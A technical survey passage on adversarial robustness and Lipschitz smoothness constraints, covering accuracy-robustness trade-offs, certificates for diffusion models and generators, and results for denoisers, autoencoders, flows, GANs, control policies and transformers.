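Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found an average accuracy drop of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, although one robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points.

Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a dataset where robustness and accuracy necessarily conflict. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many others each carry a weak signal of the label. Together, the weak features almost determine the label. An attacker who can shift each feature by twice the strength of this signal can make all the weak features indicate the wrong label. Their theorem implies that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses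 only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. The result requires that the strong feature is imperfect and that the attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), who introduced TRADES, give a simpler example. Two classes alternate along a line, in intervals no longer than the attacker's reach. A perfectly accurate classifier fails on every attacked input, because a boundary is always within reach. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, even under attack. This example depends on the classes being very close together.

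*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replies that real image classes are not that close. In four image datasets, the distance between classes was much larger than the perturbations researchers usually test. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfect classifier can measure the distance from an image to each class, divide it by $r$, and choose the class with the smallest result. These scaled distances have a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$, and a perturbation shorter than $r$ leaves the image closer to its own class than to any other. Conversely, as *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out, a classifier that fits two nearby training points of different classes must be steep between them.

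Building the perfect classifier requires every possible image of each class, which no training set can provide. The measured separation is also optimistic, because it is the distance between the closest pair of images, which adding more images can reduce but never increase. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson et al. estimate that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Perfect robust accuracy therefore seems impossible, even in principle, at the usual per-pixel limit.

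Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any training-set size, there are classification problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and perfect accuracy on clean data is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over these problems, is below 51%. The theorem uses specially constructed data, so it shows that a shortage of training data can cause a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but not that it does so for photographs.

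### Loss, model size or data?

Béthune and colleagues (2022), in *Pay Attention to Your Loss*, argue that a Lipschitz limit does not in itself make a classifier less accurate. Dividing all the logits of a network by its Lipschitz constant gives a function with a constant of 1 and the same predictions. If the classes do not overlap, a function with this constant can separate them perfectly.

They attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss function used in training. With two classes, a correctly classified image whose logits differ by 0.1 gets a probability of only 52.5%, so cross-entropy can still be reduced by widening the gap. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can widen the gap for most images only by misclassifying some near the boundary. Dividing the logits by a small number, called the temperature, reduces this pressure. At a temperature of 0.01, the same gap gives a probability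 above 99.99%, and training can focus on the remaining mistakes.

The LipNeXt results support this explanation. The two-billion-parameter network has the same architecture and Lipschitz limit in both ImageNet tests, but its clean accuracy falls from 57.0% to 41.0% when it is trained for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14. The 16-point drop therefore comes from training for the larger radius.

A network made of orthogonal layers may not be able to represent every function that Béthune and colleagues' argument allows. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some constrained architectures can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but only if the function has a single output. The question is still open for functions with multiple outputs, such as score networks, which have as many outputs as inputs.

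Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that model size also matters. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ input values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The theorem assumes some label noise, inputs spread out like a high-dimensional Gaussian or a mixture of a few such distributions, and parameters that are not extremely large. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$.

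For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is roughly 154 million. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels it is about 193 billion, nearly a hundred times the parameter count of the largest LipNeXt model. For a model of that size, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of order 10, so a network limited to 1 could not fit the training set that closely. But photographs vary in far fewer than $d$ independent directions, which reduces the number of parameters needed. The theorem also gives only a lower bound, so a large network is not automatically smooth.

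Network size and training data both seem to affect certified accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening LipNeXt fourfold raised certified accuracy at perturbation length 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, however, doubling the width raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at length 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Training the wider network with generated images raised that figure to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

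Much of the measured loss in accuracy therefore comes from the training target, small networks and limited data. The rest depends on the size of the perturbation, because an accurate classifier must change its output when a perturbation is large enough to alter what the image shows.

### Limits that are too strict or in the wrong place

Rosca and colleagues use a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents to show that a strict Lipschitz limit can reduce accuracy. A network with spectral normalisation and a Lipschitz constant of 1 separated the crescents poorly, while an ordinary network with a gradient penalty near the training points separated them well. Raising the limit to 10 improved the fit considerably, and so did scaling up the data without changing the limit.

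How much a Lipschitz limit of 1 restricts a network therefore depends on the distance between the classes. If that distance doubles, a network with the same limit can produce twice as large a gap between its logits. Raising the limit tenfold has much the same effect on the loss as lowering the temperature tenfold, so this experiment is consistent with Béthune and colleagues' explanation.

Rosca and colleagues also object that a global limit forces the network to be smooth across the whole space of possible pixel values, although natural images occupy only a tiny part of it. Smoothness outside that part doesn't help clean accuracy, but it may help security, because an attacker who controls a diffusion model's intermediate states can move them away from the data, where a gradient penalty applied near the data gives no protection.

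A constraint also changes how training proceeds. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, found that smoothness regularisation improved reinforcement learning, but that changes to the optimiser could produce the same gain. So a performance difference between a constrained and an unconstrained network is not always due to the smoothness of the finished model.

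### What could a certificate promise for a generator?

For an image generator, the most direct guarantee limits the distance between two outputs, because there is no predicted class and so no logit gap to convert into a radius. If the whole generator $G$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the user accepts an output change of length up to $\tau$, the certified radius is $\tau/L$.

Choosing $\tau$ is difficult because pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. In a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, a perturbation of 8/255 in every value has a length of 27.8. For an editor with $L=1$, the guarantee would permit an output change of the same length, which is enough to turn a patch of 16 by 16 pixels from black to white and could open or close an eye in a portrait.

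A guarantee can instead cover the distribution of outputs. If an attacker moves each starting point by at most $\eta$, the 2-Wasserstein distance between the original and altered output distributions is at most $L\eta$. This protects the overall mix of images but not any particular image, since an attacker could turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat without changing the distribution.

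Random noise can provide a third kind of guarantee without limiting the network's slope. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading ways to certify classifiers against perturbations of limited length. A smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. Brau and colleagues explain that the noise makes the vote's probabilities change smoothly, even if the underlying classifier is steep.

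The same reasoning applies to SDEdit. If it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a photograph, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the probability of any outcome by at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\right)-1 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Nothing the model does afterwards can increase this difference, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a perturbation of length 0.5, the limit is 38 percentage points. For the perturbation of length 27.8, it is practically 100 points, so the guarantee is worthless.

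### Why a smooth one-step generator cannot fit separated modes

When classes are far apart, a classifier can change its output slowly between them. That distance is a problem for a generator, though, because it should produce images on both sides and nothing in between.

Consider a generator that turns Gaussian noise of variance 1 into an image in one step. Suppose the data form two equally common groups a distance $D$ apart. Two noise vectors that produce images in different groups must be at least $D/L$ apart, so a strip of that width separates the noise assigned to one group from the noise assigned to the other. Noise vectors in the strip produce images that belong to neither group. If the generator produces both groups equally often, a property of Gaussian distributions called isoperimetry implies that the share of these stray images is at least

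$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2L}\right)-1 .$$

For $D=2$, this is 68% with a Lipschitz constant of 1, 8% with a constant of 10, and 0.8% with a constant of 100.

The generator can avoid stray images by neglecting one group. With $D=2$ and $L=1$, if stray images are kept to 1%, fewer than one image in 100,000 comes from the rarer group. Rosca and colleagues suggest measuring smoothness in a learned feature space, where images of cats and dogs are closer together, so that a smooth model is less likely to neglect either group.

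In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona and colleagues (2022) prove that one-step generators need a large Lipschitz constant to fit separated modes. Diffusion models did not have this limitation in their experiments, because a diffusion model applies its network many times and many small stretches can combine into a large one.

The earlier example with data at +1 and −1 shows how far this goes. Let the denoiser's slope be at most $K$. During deterministic sampling, a disturbance can then grow by a factor of at most

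$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{start}}}{\sigma_{\text{end}}}\right)^{K-1} .$$

The ideal denoiser's slope does not exceed 1 until the noise level falls to 1, so a network with any limit of at least 1 can match it up to that point. From there to $\sigma=0.01$, the limits have the following effects, if the model still produces both points equally often:

| Limit on the denoiser's slope | Largest growth of a disturbance | Smallest share of stray samples |
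|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 48% |
| 1.5 | 10-fold | 4.8% |
| 2 | 100-fold | 0.5% |
| 3 | 10,000-fold | 0.005% |

The ideal denoiser has a slope of 25 midway between the points at $\sigma=0.2$, but a slope limit of 2 is enough to keep stray samples to about one in 200. With many sampling steps, the network can therefore be fairly smooth at each step.

A strict Lipschitz limit on the score network does not make the whole sampler smooth. A deterministic sampler still maps each starting noise vector to one image, so the formula for one-step generators applies to the whole process. Therefore, no certificate for the whole sampler can guarantee that a tiny perturbation near the midpoint leaves the output unchanged, unless the model produces stray images or neglects one of the points.

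A stochastic sampler spreads the decision over many noise draws, so no single draw needs to have much influence. The formula still applies to all the Gaussian draws taken together, because it does not depend on their number. Such a sampler can be insensitive to a change in its starting noise and still produce both groups, but an attacker who controls the fresh noise can still determine the result.

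## Do smoothness penalties protect other generative, reconstruction and control models?

Smoothness penalties and Lipschitz limits have made several other kinds of model harder to attack, most clearly image denoisers and game-playing policies. They help less with deblurring and language modelling, where some small changes in the input should change the output a lot.

### Image denoising

A network that removes noise from photographs does the same job as a diffusion model's denoiser at one noise level, so results on these networks are the closest evidence available from outside diffusion models. They are also easier to attack properly, because they run only once. Krainovic and colleagues use PGD to search for the perturbation of a given length that most increases the squared error.

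They first solve a simple case exactly. The clean images are Gaussian and vary only in some directions. The best linear defence discards everything outside those directions and multiplies the rest by a factor $\alpha$. If the clean signal has energy (average squared length) 1, the noise in those directions has energy $s$, and the perturbation has length $\varepsilon<1$, the factor is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+s}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{1+s-\varepsilon^2}}\right) .$$

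When $s=0.25$ and the perturbation has a quarter of the signal's energy ($\varepsilon=0.5$), the ordinary denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8 and the robust one by 0.6. The robust denoiser lowers the error under attack from 0.72 to 0.64 but raises the error without an attack from 0.20 to 0.25. No linear denoiser has a lower error under attack in this case, so even the best linear defence removes only about a ninth of the worst-case error. Training with the right amount of added noise or with a Jacobian penalty produces exactly this denoiser.

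The lower slope may be an acceptable trade-off for restoration, but in a diffusion model it would cut the implied variance of the clean data from 1 to 0.375.

An attacker can erase the picture if the perturbation has more energy than the signal, so the best robust denoiser outputs zero for every input. Krainovic and colleagues trained neural networks against such large perturbations, and these networks did the same.

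A Jacobian penalty, added noise and adversarial training gave similar worst-case errors on greyscale photographs with a small U-net, a common type of image-to-image network. Weight decay did worse. This comparison is the best evidence that a Jacobian penalty can protect a denoiser as well as adversarial training does.

The methods differ more at large perturbations. When Krainovic and colleagues tuned them for perturbations with 30% of the image's energy, training with added noise produced visibly smoother pictures than the Jacobian penalty or adversarial training. It still had a slightly lower squared error than the Jacobian penalty on unattacked greyscale images. On unattacked colour images, it had a lower error than adversarial training, by a margin that grew with the perturbation size. Squared error favours a blurred average of the plausible details over a sharp guess that may be wrong,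 so the method with the lowest error does not always produce the sharpest picture.

### Deblurring and medical scans

Krainovic and colleagues also trained networks to sharpen blurred photographs and to reconstruct knee scans from incomplete magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) data. These networks are more fragile than an ordinary denoiser. In the paper's examples, perturbations with 3% of the measurement's energy visibly disturb the denoiser's output, while 0.3% is enough for the MRI network and 0.1% for the deblurring network.

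Deblurring is sensitive to perturbations because it has to amplify what the blur weakened. Suppose a blur reduces some fine detail to a tenth of its strength, the detail has an original variance of 1, and the measurement noise has variance 0.0025. The most accurate linear estimate multiplies the measurement by 8, along with any perturbation an attacker adds to it. Training with extra noise of variance 0.01 lowers the factor to 4.4, which nearly halves the attacker's effect, but it also raises the squared error on that detail from 0.20 to 0.36 without an attack.

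Much of this sensitivity comes from the task, since classical reconstruction methods without neural networks are similarly sensitive, according to work that Krainovic and colleagues cite. Added noise improved robustness on both tasks, but adversarial training improved it more. In their linear theory, the two methods work equally well if the measurement weakens every direction by the same amount, and differ slightly otherwise. Krainovic and colleagues tested the Jacobian penalty only on denoising. In the linear theory it is equivalent to added noise, so it would probably have the same disadvantage.

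### Jacobian penalties for iterative restoration

Some restoration methods repeatedly alternate between running a denoiser and pulling the image back towards the measurement. This loop may never settle if the denoiser amplifies changes. Pesquet and colleagues in 2021 and Hurault and colleagues in 2022 used Jacobian penalties to make such loops converge. Pesquet's group penalises the spectral norm of $2J-I$, where $J$ is the denoiser's Jacobian, and Hurault's group penalises that of $I-J$. Both penalties take effect only when the norm is close to or above 1.

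When $J$ is symmetric, the first condition keeps every slope of the denoiser between 0 and 1, and the second keeps them between 0 and 2. The slopes of the score then lie between $-1/\sigma^2$ and 0 under the first condition, and between $-1/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$ under the second. Both ranges include every negative slope that a true score can have, so neither penalty has to flatten the slopes that erase disturbances during sampling. An ordinary norm penalty on the score does flatten them.

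The two conditions would have very different effects on a diffusion model. In the earlier example with data at +1 and −1, limiting the denoiser's slope to 1 left at least 48% of samples astray, while limiting it to 2 left only 0.5% astray. The second condition therefore looks promising as a penalty for score networks, although both groups designed their penalties for convergence rather than defence.

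### Autoencoders

An autoencoder, such as the one in Stable Diffusion, pairs an encoder with a decoder. Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022) work with decoders for shapes in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*. The decoder takes a code and a point in space and outputs the signed distance from that point to the shape's surface. A shape should change gradually as its code changes, so users want a smooth decoder even when adversarial attacks are not a concern.

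One of their experiments shows how penalising slope at selected points can make a network steeper elsewhere. They trained a network to represent a cat when the code was 0 and a circle when it was 1, and penalised its slope at codes of 1/3 and 2/3. The network became flat at those two points and changed from cat to circle between 0 and 1/3. An output that changes by 1 between codes 0 and 1 has a slope of 1 if the change is spread evenly, but an average slope of 3 if it all happens in the first third. A Jacobian penalty on a score network could similarly push steep slopes into regions that noisy training samples rarely reach, where an attacker could look for them.

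Liu and colleagues instead penalise an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that depends only on the weights. Each layer has its own trainable limit, and the penalty is proportional to the product of these limits. The bound holds for every code, including those that never occur in training.

One experiment used a single gradient step to attack the codes of an autoencoder trained on MNIST digits. The penalty lowered the average change in signed distance from 0.06 to 0.03 and the largest from 0.34 to 0.16. The average squared norm of the Jacobian hardly changed, at 1.009 compared with 1.021, but its largest value fell from 23.7 to 9.4, so monitoring only the average norm would have missed almost the whole effect. The attack was weak, however, and a longer search might do more damage to both networks.

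Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, add a guarantee. In a variational autoencoder the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the model draws a random code from the corresponding Gaussian. Suppose that the encoder's mean has Lipschitz constant $b$, the decoder has constant $a$, and the standard deviations are fixed and form a vector $\varsigma$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the mean by at most $b\|\delta\|$, the random draws add some spread, and the decoder stretches the total by at most $a$. Markov's inequality then limits the probability that the reconstruction changes by more than $r$:

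$$P(\text{change}>r)\le\frac{a^2\left(b^2\|\delta\|^2+4\|\varsigma\|^2\right)}{r^2} .$$

Barrett and colleagues tested this on MNIST with $r=8$ and a required probability of one half. With $\|\varsigma\|=0.1$ and both Lipschitz constants at 5, the formula guarantees robustness to perturbations of length up to 0.22. The guaranteed length falls to 0.05 when both constants are 10. The permitted change of $r=8$ is also very large compared with the length of a typical MNIST image, about 9.4, so a reconstruction could turn into a different digit without violating the guarantee.

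Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often loose. Under actual attacks, the constrained models withstood larger perturbations on average than an ordinary model. Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Smaller constants made the reconstructions too poor, and larger constants left the models no more robust than ordinary ones.

Adversarial training is the alternative to smoothness penalties, and it seems to work at a larger scale. A diffusion transformer trained briefly on codes from Lee and colleagues' robust Stable Diffusion encoder had an FID of 91.27, compared with 91.54 for one trained on the original encoder's codes, so the robust codes were no harder to learn from.

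### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into Gaussian noise. It computes the image's likelihood exactly:

$$\log p(x)=\log \mathcal{N}(f(x);0,I)+\log\left|\det J_f(x)\right| ,$$

where the first term is the log-density of the noise and the second accounts for how much the network stretches space. A flow meets the same difficulty as a diffusion model that scores likelihoods. In a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.01, the correct flow has a slope of 100. A perturbation of 0.1 moves an average image's noise value by 10, which lowers the log-likelihood by 50.

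Limiting the slope to 10 would reduce that drop to 0.5. But the stretching term would fall by 2.3 for every image, and the other term would offset only 0.5 of that. Clean images would therefore lose 1.8 nats, or about 2.6 bits, for each such direction.

*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) found this kind of trade-off in practice. It demonstrated attacks on the flows GLOW and RealNVP. Adversarial training made the flows more robust but lowered the likelihood they assigned to unperturbed data. A hybrid form of adversarial training improved robustness with only a marginal drop in that likelihood. None of these experiments used a smoothness penalty, so they support using one only indirectly, because adversarial training and smoothness penalties are similar for small perturbations.

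### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the critic, which scores images. In the Wasserstein version, training pushes the critic to score real images much higher than generated ones, but its Lipschitz constant may not exceed 1. The difference in scores therefore reflects the distance between the images, and its gradient is useful for improving the generator. Without the limit, the difference could grow without bound. Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation for GAN training in 2018.

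In GANs, the smoothness limit applies only to the critic, which developers usually discard after training. The generator can be as steep as the data require, and a one-step generator has to be very steep to produce well-separated groups of images. GANs have long been trained with smoothness limits, which is evidence that these limits can stabilise training, but not that they protect the finished generator.

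### Control policies

A control policy chooses an action from an observation, such as a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints. Smoothing a diffusion policy's response to its noisy actions does not protect it against attacks through the camera. The policies in this section are ordinary networks with a limit on their response to the observation, which is the input the attacker changes.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained policies to play Pong, where the maximum score is 21. They compared several layer types that keep the Lipschitz constant below a chosen bound. Sandwich layers limit a linear map and its activation function together, so individual weight matrices may stretch their inputs as long as the whole layer does not. The last column of the table gives the average length of perturbation an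 attacker needed to make the policy lose.

| Layers | Lipschitz bound | Score without attack | Attack length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Orthogonal | 20 | 20.0 | 129 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

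With sandwich layers and a bound of 10, the attacker needed a perturbation more than ten times as large, and the policy lost only 0.6 points without an attack. Spectral normalisation did much worse at the same nominal bound because it made the network much less steep than the bound allowed. With a bound of 20, the steepest response Barbara and colleagues could find was about 6 with spectral normalisation, 12 with sandwich layers and 17 with orthogonal layers.

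The attack maximises the change in the policy's output at each frame, because Pong does not provide the gradients needed to attack the final score. An attacker who planned several frames ahead might succeed with a smaller perturbation. To beat the smooth policy, however, this attack had to change what the picture showed, by hiding the puck and making the opponent's paddle appear in a different place.

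Barbara and colleagues also trained policies to swing a pendulum upright. The best policy for this task switches abruptly between pushing one way and the other. With sandwich layers and a bound of 4, the reward was −157, compared with −153 for an ordinary network. Under an attack of length 0.11, the bounded policy still held the pendulum upright, with minor oscillations, while the ordinary one failed. This attack used gradients of the reward through the simulator, so it was a more demanding test than the one on Pong. A bound of 3 was strict enough to harm performance even without an attack.

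In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) study policies that imitate an expert's recorded actions. They adapt Liu and colleagues' penalty so that it applies only while the product of the layer limits exceeds a chosen target. They compare it with SR²L, a local penalty that searches near each recorded state for the perturbation that most changes the action. SR²L closely resembles the worst-case consistency penalty that Briglia and colleagues used on diffusion models. Each cell gives the average reward without noise and then under the most damaging kind of noise tested.

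| Task | Ordinary | Local penalty | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 → 889 | 3,182 → 873 | 3,330 → 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 4,378 → 1,394 | 4,418 → 1,379 | 4,370 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 → 2,348 | 5,449 → 2,430 | 5,313 → 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 → 186 | 440 → 177 | 473 → 207 |

The global penalty raised the worst-case reward by between 11% and 63% and lowered the reward without noise by at most about 2%. The local penalty had almost no effect, possibly because it covers only the neighbourhood of the expert's states, whereas a disturbed robot soon reaches states the expert never visited. Wu and colleagues also had to adapt SR²L from reinforcement learning, so it may not have performed as well as it could. Results vary widely between episodes, with standard deviations above 1,500 on Walker2D under attack, and each method had only four training runs.

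Wu and colleagues also prove a certificate. For a policy that chooses its actions at random, the total reward lost to an attacker is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times\text{the largest change in the action probabilities} ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. In CartPole, with two actions, a Lipschitz target of 10 and noise of up to 0.1, their formula permits the probabilities to change by 2. On the scale they use, such a change can never exceed 1. Even a change of 1 would allow a loss of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is more than the largest total reward the policy could earn, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing for this policy, and the evidence for its robustness comes entirely from the tests.

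### Transformers and language models

Transformers are the hardest models to keep smooth, partly because the slope of ordinary attention has no upper bound. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) points out that residual connections also loosen the available bounds. Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually change the architecture instead.

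Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, make three main changes. An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every block even if the block doesn't stretch its input. They take a weighted average of the two instead. They also scale down the dot products from which attention computes its weights, and after every training step they limit how far each weight matrix can stretch its input. They trained 145-million-parameter language models on web text and measured how often each correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word).

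| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a guarantee because it permits almost any change in the output. The model's real sensitivity is probably far lower. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside the model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

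A small Lipschitz bound hurt performance much less on an easier task. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's works had a bound below 2 and a lower loss than a standard published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

They tested attacks only on a simple image classifier. Two networks, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, each classified 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. The two also used different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound.

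Even a small Lipschitz bound would offer a language model limited protection. A user who attacks through the prompt has to replace, add or delete whole tokens, and the vectors for different tokens are some distance apart. Newhouse and colleagues cap the root-mean-square size of these vectors at 1, so replacing one token with an unrelated one can move the input by about 1.4. A bound of 10 then allows the output to move by 14, easily enough to change the predicted token.

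Correct predictions also depend sharply on single words. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" differ by one word but have different correct continuations. This may help explain why accuracy fell so far under the tightest limit, although the limit could also have made the model harder to train.

### How steep does the right answer have to be?

The best Lipschitz limit depends on the task. Wu and colleagues used 50 for Hopper and 5 for Humanoid, and the pendulum policy did well with 4 but not with 3. Limits from different studies are not comparable because the inputs have different scales. Across tasks, however, a limit below the steepness that the task requires harms performance, and one far above it gives little protection.

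Smoothing therefore helps most where the right output changes little with small changes in the input. The correct move in Pong hardly depends on small changes in brightness, and most changes to single pixels should have little effect on a denoiser's output. Deblurring, exact likelihoods and next-word prediction all require steep responses, so a penalty that makes these models more stable also makes them less accurate. A diffusion model's denoiser has to be smooth in some directions but steep in others.
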